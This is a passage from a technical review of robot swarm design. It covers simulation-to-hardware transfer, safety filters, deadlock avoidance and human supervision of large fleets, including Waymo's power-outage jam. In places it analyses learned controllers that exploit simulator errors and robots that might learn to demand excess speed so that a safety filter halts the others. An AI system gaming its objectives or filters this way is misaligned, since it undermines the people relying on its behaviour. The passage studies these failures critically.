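The first term depends on the difference in light between the left and right sensors, $c_L - c_R$, and the second on a random signal, $W$. The cooperation parameter $C$ sets the balance between them, from random wandering at 0 to pure light-following at 1. The direction $d$ is 1 when the robot drives forwards and −1 when it backs away with a load. The other symbols are all constants except $K$, the deposition rate.

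The sign of $K$ also determines where robots pick up and drop cylinders. With $K = 1$, they pick up cylinders in dim places and drop them in bright ones, so a pile grows where the robots gather. With $K = -1$, they do the reverse, so they dig in bright places.

A robot that follows light and also produces it can become trapped, circling in its own light. The researchers made the robots just insensitive enough to light that one alone escapes, but five or more together form a trap. The pile starts wherever such a trap forms, although no rule specifies the location.

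The researchers ran five building trials at each of five values of $C$. At low values the robots left scattered deposits, while at $C = 1$ they built one large, roughly round pile more quickly. For the digging test the researchers set $C$ to 1 and $K$ to −1, and the robots tunnelled through seven layers of cylinders. The researchers started the tunnel with a spot of light about 4 cm wide, because the robots might not have gathered at the material by themselves.

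Harvard SEAS's *Simple Robots That Collectively Build and Excavate Are Inspired By Ants* reports that the same swarm can switch between building and digging. The experiments support this only in a limited sense, because building and digging took place in separate runs, with $K$ fixed in each. Nobody tested whether a swarm halfway through building a pile could switch to removing it. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes switching during a run, though for a simpler task. In that work, 20 physical robots formed one pattern, then another, then the first again, as the experimenters changed a single parameter.

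The Harvard designers chose whether the group builds and how compact the pile is, but not the pile's shape. They leave choosing between useful shapes to later work. No robot directs the others, but the robots coordinate through a light field that a central computer calculates, and such a field would be hard to provide on a building site.

### Searching without a target

Sometimes designers know what the robots can sense and do, but not which group behaviours are possible. Novelty search rewards a controller for making the group behave differently from anything found so far. A program summarises each run in a few measures, such as average speed and spread, and scores it by

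$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert b(x) - b_i \rVert,$$

where $b(x)$ lists the measures for controller $x$, and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the most similar results already in the archive. The search keeps moving away from familiar results, much as the curious robot arm moved on from pushing cubes. A person then looks through the archive and keeps whatever seems useful.

The measures limit what the search can find. If they include only speed and spread, a ring turning clockwise scores the same as one turning anticlockwise, and the program may discard the second. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) learns the measures instead, and also transfers behaviours from simulation to physical robots. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) takes a related approach. It uses no task reward and evolves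 networks that minimise surprise, in the hope that the robots will assemble themselves into structures.

Novelty search doesn't let anyone choose a behaviour in advance, but it can show which behaviours are possible. Relying on human selection also makes the result depend on who does the selecting. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* makes this criticism of semi-automatic design in general, in which a person inspects each result, changes some settings and runs the search again.

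### Neural networks against prepared modules

A designer who can score the group's success can let an optimiser work out how each robot should behave. Mauro Birattari's group in Brussels has spent years comparing two ways of doing this for e-pucks, round robots 7 cm across. In neuro-evolution, an evolutionary algorithm adjusts a neural network that connects the sensors directly to the wheels. In automatic modular design, an optimiser combines and tunes behaviours that engineers have prepared.

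The group's modular method, Chocolate, has six behaviours: explore, stop, move towards light, move away from light, approach neighbours and avoid neighbours. It also has six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching black floor or having enough neighbours. Engineers wrote these modules once, without a particular mission in mind. The simplest of the neural networks connected each of its 25 inputs to both wheels, so it had 50 adjustable numbers.

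Hasselmann and colleagues tested Chocolate and several neural methods on the same five missions for 20 robots, using the same simulator and 200,000 simulation runs per design. In foraging, the swarm had three minutes and scored one point for each round trip between food and nest. Each method produced ten designs per mission, and the researchers ran every design unchanged on physical robots.

In simulation, the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better. On physical robots, all the neural methods did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than robots driving at random. More advanced evolutionary algorithms didn't help. Chocolate's performance also fell, but by much less.

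Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, measured the gap between simulated and real performance across seven studies, with 1,021 controllers designed for 45 missions. They compared each controller's simulated score, $\hat s$, with its score on physical robots, $s$, using the squared relative error $\left((\hat s - s)/s\right)^2$. They also tested the controllers in a second simulator that the optimisers had not used.

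| Source of the controller | Median error, original simulator | Median error, second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-evolution | almost 26 | 1 |
| Modular design | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Human designers | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Taking the square roots of these figures shows that the original simulator was typically wrong by about five times the real score for neural controllers, but by 32% for modular ones and 28% for human designs. The neural figure is so high partly because the neural swarms achieved so little, and dividing by a score near zero inflates the relative error.

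Simulation was also a poor way to choose between two designs. Over 43,520 pairs, the original simulator correctly predicted which design did better on real robots 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the second simulator did so 54% of the time. The second simulator is much better for detecting inflated scores than for finding the best controller.

In a later study, robots marked the floor themselves instead of relying on a projector. Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, equipped eight e-pucks with ultraviolet lamps and coated the floor with a material that turns magenta under ultraviolet light and fades in about 50 seconds. In one mission, robots scored two points per time step in a blue region and one in a green region, but the coloured lights went out halfway through. Swarms designed by Habanero, the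 group's modular method, used the marks to gather in the blue region and stay near it in the dark. On physical robots, the swarms controlled by neural networks did no better than random movement.

### Why fewer options may transfer better

The Brussels group attributes the difference to overfitting, in which the neural controllers exploit errors in the simulator, as the quadruped of Kordos and colleagues did without its limits. In the experiments of Hasselmann and colleagues, simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while physical robots got stuck. A flexible network can come to depend on this sliding in more ways than a controller made from a few prepared behaviours can.

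Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 independent candidates that would all score 10 on real robots, and the simulator adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score. The winner's simulated score will be about $10 + 3.2\sigma$ on average. If the candidates exploit the simulator in very different ways, so that $\sigma = 3$, the winner appears to score nearly 20. If prepared modules reduce $\sigma$ to 0.5, it appears to score 11.6. Comparing more candidates widens the gap between the winner's simulated and real scores, because the largest error grows with the number of candidates.

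Random driving, which nobody optimised, supports this account because it performed about the same in simulation and reality. So the simulator was reasonably accurate for behaviour that had not adapted to the simulator's flaws.

But the modules are also good behaviours that experts wrote for this robot, so their quality may matter as much as their small number. A restricted set of options evidently doesn't guarantee transfer. In a study by Salman and colleagues, human designers also built controllers from modules, but their designs for one mission, gathering anywhere in the arena, worked in simulation and failed on the physical robots. The robots got trapped in their own marks and formed separate clusters.

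Automatically generated modules could help separate the two explanations. In *Automatic modular design of robot swarms based on repertoires of behaviors*, Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2022) used novelty search to produce small neural networks, then combined them with an optimiser. If such modules transfer to hardware as well as hand-written ones do, the restriction itself explains most of their success there.

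The evidence also does not show that neural networks in general transfer badly. The racing drones and walking robots described earlier used them successfully on hardware. The networks in the Brussels studies were small, and the researchers who compared the methods had invented the modular one. Restriction also limits what a swarm can do. Chocolate, for example, cannot produce a swarm that leaves trails, even when trails would be useful. Engineers made this possible in Habanero by adding modules for laying and following trails.

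Group behaviour can still emerge when the modules are restricted. None of Habanero's modules is designed to remember a colour after the lights go out. The group remembered it because some robots marked the floor and others responded to the marks.

### How far the guarantees reach

The methods differ in what a designer may conclude before deploying the robots.

| Method | What it establishes | Main condition |
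|---|---|---|
| Proof from local views | The rules cannot deadlock or cycle forever | Robots sense and move as in the model |
| Phase diagram | The behaviour appeared in most or all sampled runs | Settings lie well inside a mapped region |
| Novelty search | The behaviour is possible in the simulator | The measures can detect it |
| Neuro-evolution | The controller scores well in the simulator | It doesn't exploit the simulator's errors |
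| Modular design | The same, usually with a smaller loss on hardware | Suitable modules exist |

The physical evidence comes from small groups: six robots for milling, eight for spreading out and for floor marking, and 20 for Chocolate's missions. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also used simulation to test larger groups and eight e-pucks to test the transfer to hardware. Even one extra robot can matter, as the break-up at seven TurboPis shows, so these results don't guarantee the same behaviour in a group of 500.

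It is also uncertain whether findings from research platforms such as the e-puck will carry over to the more advanced robots that real applications need, according to *Towards applied swarm robotics*. The Brussels group has begun to test this by moving controllers between platforms. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) predicts that such moves will cause problems much like those of moving from simulation to reality.

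A designer can therefore choose a group behaviour in advance if it is simple enough to define, the robots closely match the model, and the group stays near the size tested. Otherwise, the choice is provisional until physical robots have produced the behaviour.

### A proposal for "controlled emergence"

Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, want to put the forward and inverse problems into one mathematical framework. They list the parts of any such system, including the robots' states, local rules, outside disturbances, the target and the constraints. The designer then looks for rules that keep set minimums for how well people can control the group, how reproducible its behaviour is, and how far they can specify it formally.

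One of their definitions could be useful to anyone who wants to predict a swarm without simulating every robot. Let $\pi$ summarise the state $x$ of all the robots, for instance as an average position. Let $\mathcal D$ move the robots forward one step, and let $\Psi$ be a proposed law for the summary alone. The law's error is

$$\varepsilon = \sup_x \lVert \pi(\mathcal D(x)) - \Psi(\pi(x)) \rVert.$$

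The formula compares the result of moving the robots and then summarising them with the result of summarising them first and then applying the law. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the designer can ignore the individual robots. However, the formula takes the worst case over every possible arrangement. Eight robots on a floor have 24 continuous coordinates (position and heading), so engineers could usually only estimate $\varepsilon$ from samples.

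Li and colleagues' central proposal is that mild constraints improve all three quantities together, while increasing the constraint strength, $\lambda$, too far makes the group less adaptable. A design counts as feasible if the constraint strength it needs, $\lambda^*$, does not exceed a tipping point, $\lambda_{\text{tip}}$. They report that the tipping point is unique and has an exact formula, but only if the quantities change with $\lambda$ according to an exponential model. This result is mathematical, so whether real swarms follow the model has to be tested empirically, and the abrupt edges on the milling map give reason to doubt that they do.

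Li and colleagues present the rest as a research programme. Their three hypotheses, about group size, the trade-off and minimal constraint, remain untested. They used two pilots to check that the procedure runs. In the first, with 30 simulated agents covering an area, the three quantities barely changed with $\lambda$. The second, with 40 foraging agents, showed a possible bend near $\lambda = 0.36$, which they call only a preliminary indication.

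The paper opens with a drone swarm that fails under strict constraints but recovers within three seconds when its operators relax them by about 40%. This example is an illustration assembled from other literature, not a record of a flight, so its numbers are unsuitable for setting real limits.

Li and colleagues also claim that their criterion reduces inverse design to checking an interval. That check is easy, but an engineer must first measure where the interval ends, and they call for at least 1,000 runs in ordinary settings and 10,000 where safety is critical. The framework would save effort if it could predict a boundary that nobody had measured, such as the number of TurboPis at which a ring falls apart.

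## Can designers examine and limit learned behaviour without losing its benefits?

When designers can't choose a behaviour in advance, they have to examine it once it appears to find out what it responds to, whether it serves the robots' purpose and when it fails. They may then want to keep most of it and rule out a few dangerous actions. Changing the reward is an imprecise way to do this, because retraining may also change the behaviour they want to keep.

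### A robot the others cannot see

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated predators and prey, then tried to explain why the prey moved in groups. A predator gained 1 point when it touched a prey, and the prey lost 1. Accelerating and turning carried small penalties. The reward had no term for grouping, but the prey learned to move closer together and face the same way when predators were present.

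Mi and colleagues use a tool they call the Agent Response Map to show how a trained policy would steer a prey from each point on the floor. They freeze the scene and place a virtual prey, invisible to the rest, at one point. A program works out what a prey would sense there, feeds this to the policy and records how sharply the prey would turn. Repeating this at every point gives a coloured map of the responses. They use a virtual prey because moving one of the existing prey would disturb the others and so change what it senses.

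The map showed sharp lines where the response switched turning direction. These lines matched the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the floor into regions by nearest predator. Prey that started scattered moved onto these boundaries and then travelled along them.

Mi and colleagues checked the finding in two ways. They measured how abruptly the turning command changed from place to place, and got values of about 40 near the boundaries and below 5 elsewhere. They also tracked the prey's distance from the nearest boundary, which settled at about 0.05 in the simulation's units, compared with about 0.10 for three standard rule-based models of flocking.

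Running from the nearest predator might be enough to explain the abrupt change, which weakens it as evidence for Mi and colleagues' conclusion that the agents implicitly learn the geometry of their surroundings. The policy's inputs list the predators in order of distance, so when the virtual prey crosses a boundary, a different predator moves to the top of the list. Any policy that turns away from the nearest predator would produce a sharp line there. For example, if two predators stand 10 m apart, a prey between them that is 4 m from the left one runs right, and a prey 6 m from it runs left, so both end up near the middle.

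The distance measurement is better evidence, because it records where the prey actually went. But it doesn't show how often they were caught, so we can't tell from it whether gathering on the boundary helps them survive. The predators also stood still for much of the test, which makes the pattern easier to see than it would be in a continuous chase. All the reported tests were simulated.

In a second task, robots spread out to fill a target shape, such as a star or the letter B. This time the researchers mapped the output of the critic, a network that estimates future reward during training. The values were highest in the empty centre at first, then peaked near the edge as the centre filled. This is less of a discovery, because the reward already required robots to explore empty space. The map also shows estimated reward at each position, and the robot may not steer towards the highest values.

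### Taking an input away

Mi and colleagues also examined which inputs the prey needed. A statistical analysis suggested that the position of the nearest predator was the main influence on turning. To test for causes, they retrained the policy with some inputs removed. Prey still lined up and formed a herd when they could not sense their neighbours' headings, but showed no coordination when they could not sense relative positions.

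Retraining a policy without an input shows whether a herd can still form. An engineer who wants to build a cheaper robot with fewer sensors needs this test, but it doesn't show whether the original policy was using the input. To find that out, engineers have to hide the input from the finished policy, as the Tartu team did with stop lines. An engineer investigating an accident needs this second test, run on the policy that was in use at the time.

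Neither test shows when a behaviour will fail. Each response map covers one arrangement of predators and prey, with one heading and speed for the virtual prey. Engineers can draw more maps for other cases, such as a broken robot or a blocked exit, but only for cases they think of.

### How a safety filter works

Engineers can limit a policy without understanding it. A safety filter is a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out, and alters the action if it would break a stated limit. One common kind uses a control barrier function. The designer writes a margin $h$, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, and the filter permits only actions that satisfy

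$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall, so that $h$ is its distance minus 0.5 m, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. Driving straight at the wall at speed $v$ reduces $h$ at the rate $v$, so when the wall is 1.5 m away and $h$ is 1 m, the condition becomes $v \leq 1$ m/s. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 1 m from the wall and to zero at half a metre. If the robot starts 1.5 m away and always drives at the limit, its margin after $t$ seconds is $e^{-t}$ metres, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

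If the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest one that satisfies it:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition on } h.$$

Suppose the policy commands 2 m/s at 45° to the wall, again from 1.5 m away. This is 1.41 m/s towards the wall and 1.41 m/s along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the robot still gets past. In the middle of the room, the filter changes nothing. A learned behaviour can therefore survive largely intact if most of it takes place away from the limits.

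Raising $\alpha$ lets the robot approach faster and brake later. With $\alpha = 4$, it may drive at 4 m/s when the margin is 1 m, but staying under the speed cap as the margin shrinks then requires braking at 16 m/s², which few wheeled robots can do. A robot that can only brake at 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop from that speed. It may have no safe action left once the margin is small, so a filter for real machines has to account for braking limits.

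### When a limit costs nothing

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not make learning harder or lower the performance a robot can reach, as robotics researchers have often assumed it does. They consider a perfect filter, which overrides an action only if it could put the robot in a state from which nothing it does is guaranteed to avoid failure. If engineers train a policy with this filter on and keep it on afterwards, the best policy they can find earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

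The filter leaves every safe action available and turns each unsafe action into a duplicate of a safe one. The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that training starts from safe states, and that the physics and rewards stay the same.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car. One version of their filter allowed an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still reach a safe stop afterwards. On two tasks, with five training runs each, the car never broke a limit and ended with at least as much reward as a car trained without a filter. When the task was to drive fast around a circle, it also learned sooner, presumably because it wasted less time near the walls. A second version, which relied on a neural network's estimate of what was safe, allowed some violations.

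The theorem compares the filtered robot with the best *safe* robot, so filtering may still lose benefits that came from taking risks. Most practical filters are also stricter than a perfect one. For example, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can stop from 2 m/s within 1 m, so a perfect filter would allow 2 m/s with 1 m left, while the rule with $\alpha = 1$ allows only 1 m/s. The assumption of a fixed world also fails when several robots learn together, because each robot's world keeps changing.

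### A thousand robots that can always stop

*GAMBIT* (Jain, Moldagalieva and colleagues, 2026) combines learned coordination with a guarantee for a whole team. Every tenth of a second, each robot on a flat floor either accelerates at 2 m/s² in one of eight directions or does not accelerate. A learned policy ranks these nine options. The policy first learned to copy a slow central planner solving problems with four robots, then improved through reinforcement learning.

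GAMBIT's reward gives the team 5 points when every robot has arrived and subtracts 0.01 per step for each robot that has not. If a robot steps aside for one second, the team loses 0.1 points, but it gains 0.3 if this saves three other robots a second each. GAMBIT's robots sometimes move away from their goals to let others pass, although the reward has no term for giving way. But the central planner's demonstrations may have included such detours, so this behaviour is not clearly emergent.

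The reward has no penalty for collisions either, because a separate procedure prevents them:

1. For each possible acceleration, the program works out a stopping trajectory, in which the robot accelerates once and then brakes as hard as it can until it stops. It discards any acceleration whose stopping trajectory hits an obstacle.
2. Robots choose in turn. Each takes its highest-ranked acceleration whose stopping trajectory is clear of those already chosen.
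3. If a choice would cross the backup trajectory of a robot that has not chosen yet, that robot chooses first.
4. A robot left with no safe choice follows its backup trajectory, which is the rest of the stopping trajectory it saved at the previous step.

The guarantee depends on the backups. If every robot can stop safely now, the procedure always finds a set of actions that leaves every robot still able to stop safely. The same argument applies at every later step. A parked robot has a safe backup from the start because it can stay where it is.

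The guarantee covers round robots of the same size that start at rest without touching anything, carry out their acceleration commands exactly, and move among fixed obstacles. The backups must also not collide with one another at the start. Real drones follow commands imperfectly, and a person walking across the floor is neither a fixed obstacle nor a robot running the procedure. Engineers would need wider margins or other protection for such cases.

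Jain and colleagues simulated the system with up to 1,024 robots and reported high arrival rates even in dense traffic. With 512 robots, it chose every robot's next action in less than 100 milliseconds. The researchers also flew eight real drones, which swapped places among obstacles at up to 2.2 m/s without colliding.

When the researchers removed the stopping procedure and instead trained the policy with a penalty for collisions, it did much worse. They suspect that a policy learns to coordinate more easily when it doesn't also have to learn to avoid crashes. The stopping procedure therefore seems to have helped the learned behaviour more than it hindered it. Its drawback showed in the remaining failures, none of which were collisions. In most of them, a robot repeated the same movements without making progress, for example in front of a gap that was wide enough for the robot but not for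 its safety margin.

### The price in late arrivals

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, measured what is lost when a filter limits robots' actions. Their controller was not learned, but the filter works on a similar principle. It blends the controller's chosen action with a stopping manoeuvre, using as much of the chosen action as it can while keeping a safe stop available. They simulated 50 trials for each team size, using robots with different steering and braking.

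| Robots | Arrived, with filter | Arrived, without | Trials that broke the safety limit without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 2% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 94.2% | 52% |
| 30 | 85.6% | 90.2% | 86% |

With the filter, the robots never broke the limit in any trial. In a team of 30, about one more robot per trial failed to arrive in time than without the filter, which is a small loss if the alternative is breaking the limit in six trials out of seven. Breaking the limit doesn't always mean a collision, though, because the limit includes some spare distance.

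The controller without the filter already used barrier conditions for each pair of robots, much like the condition on $h$. With many neighbours, these conditions can conflict. A robot may need to brake for the one ahead and speed up for the one crossing behind, but it cannot do both at once.

Checking each robot's action separately is also not enough. When Kim and colleagues let every robot choose its own blend, 26 of the 50 trials with 30 robots included pairs of actions that had passed separate checks but were unsafe together. Making a shared choice for all the robots in an encounter fixed this, but the robots then had to brake fully in 8.6% of steps during encounters, up from 0.7%. In a test with five physical robots moving at up to 0.3 m/s, the filter prevented a collision that occurred without it, but one comparison is not enough to show how often it would do so.

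### Teaching the policy to do without the filter

A central filter for a team has to check every pair of robots, or 3 pairs for three robots and 190 for twenty. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured 16.9 milliseconds per decision for twenty robots, a third of the time available. The filter also needs every robot's position and planned action. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore wanted to train with the filter and then remove it.

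A policy trained by a standard learning algorithm with the filter on collided in 98% of simulated episodes once the filter was removed. During training, the filter had turned commands to drive into an obstacle into safe swerves, so the policy never learned to avoid them. Testing the robot only with the filter on would not reveal this problem.

Gadipudi and colleagues changed the training so that the policy learned from the corrected actions the robots carried out instead of its own raw proposals. The policy also practised copying the filter's outputs in invented situations where robots were about to collide, because the filter had kept such situations out of the training data. The resulting policies, which sensed only nearby robots and obstacles, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, 300 in each of six settings. With 300 episodes per setting, the true rate in any one of them could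 still be as high as about 1%. Policies trained with three robots had no collisions with up to eight, but 3.3% of episodes with twenty robots in random layouts included a collision.

The researchers also proved that small errors don't accumulate. If the policy never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than $\bar\nu$, the margin never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and 10 cm of spare distance, a robot could constantly exceed the permitted speed by 0.1 m/s without touching anything. The proof covers robots that control their speed directly. The drones the researchers flew had learned to control acceleration, and their safety was checked only by tests.

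In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small Crazyflie drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. One failure in 18 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence. The flights did not test onboard sensing, because cameras around the room supplied the drones' positions. A computer on the ground ran the policies.

Removing the filter saves computing and communication, but the owner loses an independent check. An engineer can change a filter's minimum distance from 50 to 80 cm by editing one number, but would have to retrain and retest a policy that has learned the filter's behaviour. Keeping the filter seems wiser where there is enough computing time. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) describes one such approach, *layered safety*, which trains a team policy together with a filter. The paper reports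 shorter travel times, fewer conflicts and tests on three Crazyflie drones.

### Safe and stuck

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. The filter slows both to a stop. The margin never becomes negative, so the filter has worked as designed, but neither robot will reach its destination. This is a deadlock, the same fault that Coppola's method checks for in swarms.

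Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, designed a controller to make such stand-offs unstable. It isn't learned. Each robot has an internal number $z$ that makes it speed up when positive and slow down when negative. A simplified version of the rule is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + \tanh(kz),$$

where $k$ grows as a conflict becomes more urgent. If $k$ is below 1, $z$ returns to zero and the robot keeps its normal speed. If $k$ is 2, zero becomes unstable, and the smallest nudge sends $z$ to about 0.96 or −0.96. In the full system, the feedback runs through the robots' movements. A robot that will reach the crossing slightly earlier speeds up, which gives the other more reason to slow down.

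Sinhmar and colleagues call the result a "controllable emergent property". The designers can prove that a crossing order will form and that every conflict will clear in finite time, even though nobody assigns the order. The proof assumes that all the robots cooperate and have adequate sensors and brakes. It also excludes head-on encounters, so the robots in the corridor would still need a separate planner to send one of them back.

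### Who has to wait

A limit on distance doesn't settle which robot gives way, and a filter can influence this in ways its designer did not intend. Suppose two robots are approaching each other with a margin of 1 m and $\alpha = 1$, so their combined speed may be at most 1 m/s. If one commands 1.5 m/s and the other 0.5 m/s, the smallest correction takes 0.5 m/s from each, which leaves the first moving at 1 m/s and the second standing still. If the first had commanded only 1 m/s, it would have moved at 0.75 m/s and the second at 0.25 m/s.

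So a robot gets more of the road by commanding more speed than it needs. If each robot trains with this filter and is rewarded for its own progress, it could learn to command excess speed, and the filter would stop the others to make room. GAMBIT's training discourages similar behaviour by penalising robots when the safety procedure overrides their chosen actions.

Designers can also set priority between robots separately from learned behaviour. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) adds a "yielding matrix", a table of numbers that sets how far each robot gives way to each other robot. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou derive conditions on the table that rule out deadlocks, and test the method in simulation. The table makes right of way an explicit choice that people can inspect and dispute.

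Without such a rule, a filter will not distinguish lawful conventions from unlawful ones. The main-road cars in Tartu that gave way to side-road traffic had no collisions in the staged encounters, so a filter that only kept cars apart would rarely have intervened. A similar filter would let twenty delivery robots file past a waiting pedestrian, as long as each kept half a metre away.

### Harms that nobody wrote as a limit

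A robot carrying soup can obey every distance limit and still spill it. A formula for the safety margin is hard to write because it would have to describe how soup moves in a bowl. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes filters that learn such margins from camera images, including one that keeps a robot arm from spilling a container's contents. Engineers can therefore limit more kinds of harm, but someone still has to think of spilling and teach the filter to recognise it. Learned margins can also be wrong, as the violations under Oh and colleagues' neural filter show.

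A robot can behave in unwanted ways without breaking a fixed limit. For example, jerky movement may alarm people even if the robot never comes close to them. A style reward could make the robot move more smoothly, and reward conditioning would let engineers adjust that reward's weight later, but both methods only make a behaviour more or less likely and can't rule it out.

The filter can also help engineers find problems if they record what the policy proposed as well as what the robot did. A rise in corrections at one doorway would show that the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions there, before anyone is hurt. Kim and colleagues tested a related warning signal, based on whether a robot could still brake in time, on their unfiltered robots. When the signal accounted for closing speed, it preceded at least 97.8% of breaches, typically by 0.85 seconds. They don't say how often it gave a false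 alarm, which an operator would need to know before relying on it. A computer could brake within 0.85 seconds, but a person probably couldn't work out what was going wrong in that time.

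## How much human control remains when many learned robots are deployed?

Even a simple problem with a robot can take a person half a minute to sort out. A company with a thousand robots will not hire a thousand supervisors, so it must decide how many robots each person looks after and what a robot does while it waits for help.

### One operator, forty robots

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can supervise without performance falling. The usual estimate is

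$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{help}}} + 1,$$

where $T_{\text{alone}}$ is how long a robot can work unattended and $T_{\text{help}}$ is how long one intervention takes. The added 1 counts the robot that is receiving help while the others work alone. If a robot manages 19.5 minutes alone and then needs half a minute of help, the fan-out is $39 + 1 = 40$. Twenty-five operators could then supervise 1,000 robots.

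Forty is an upper limit because forty such robots fill every minute of the operator's time, and real requests sometimes overlap. If both times vary at random around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of 2.3 minutes before the operator responds, with about five of the forty robots out of action at any moment. With 25 robots per operator, the wait falls to 38 seconds, but the operator is idle for 39% of the shift.

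How long a robot can be left alone also depends on its surroundings. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, distinguishes how far a robot's performance falls during neglect from how well it recovers when a person steps in, and links both to the complexity of the situation. A learned policy may run unaided for hours in conditions like those it trained in but need help every minute in others, so fan-out measured in ordinary conditions is a poor predictor of fan-out in unusual ones.

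*Fleet-DAgger* (2022), a paper on training fleets under human supervision, builds on the idea that robots can learn from the help they receive. This should lengthen the time between requests, but the robots will probably learn the easy cases first. Suppose three requests in four take 10 seconds and the fourth takes 90, for an average of 30 seconds. If the robots learn to handle all the short ones, they request help a quarter as often, every 78 minutes instead of every 19.5. But each remaining request takes 90 seconds, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, rises only from 40 to 53.

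### When every robot needs help at once

If all 1,000 robots request help at once, each of the 25 operators faces 40 requests and needs 20 minutes to clear them. The average robot waits almost 10 minutes. Clearing the queue in two minutes would take 250 operators, and nearly all of them would be idle on a normal day.

Sycara (2016), in a set of lecture slides on human-swarm interaction, presents fan-out as a measure for robots that operate independently. Robots that run copies of one policy are independent only while their surroundings differ. A sight that confuses one of them, such as an unfamiliar road sign or the first snow of the year, is likely to confuse them all.

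On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. The company employs "fleet response" agents who answer requests from the cars, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, says the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

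Waymo paused its service, told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It didn't say how many requests there were or how long the wait was, so nobody outside the company can work out how far its staffing fell short.

More staff would not have solved everything. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't receive an answer from staff. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult when remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

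### Did learned behaviour cause the jam?

The public evidence suggests that a written procedure caused the trouble. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and had not yet refined them to match the size of its fleet. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

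Waymo has not explained why a car requests confirmation at one dark signal and crosses the next without doing so, and a learned estimate of uncertainty may play a part. The jam also fits the definition of emergent behaviour, because nobody wrote a rule or a reward for robotaxis blocking one another. But it could have happened with hand-written software too, if every car had to wait for the same few people.

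Waymo's main remedy was a fleet-wide software update (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). The update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. In effect, Waymo responded to a shortage of human attention by reducing the need for it. This is reasonable if the agents nearly always confirmed what the car was going to do anyway. But if the new instructions are wrong for some kind of junction, every car may make the same mistake there, with nobody reviewing the individual crossings.

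In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A useful test would cut the power and the phone network and remove part of the staff at the same time, since an earthquake would probably do all three.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

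The best field evidence on one person supervising many robots comes from OFFSET, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA that planned for swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied one team's trials in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, where the army has a mock town for urban training.

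A swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander seldom steered individual robots, and usually launched a mission plan prepared beforehand or issued a "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building. A program then chose nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. The tactics were programmed, so the trials are evidence about supervision rather than learned behaviour. A learned swarm could be harder to supervise if its commander found it less predictable.

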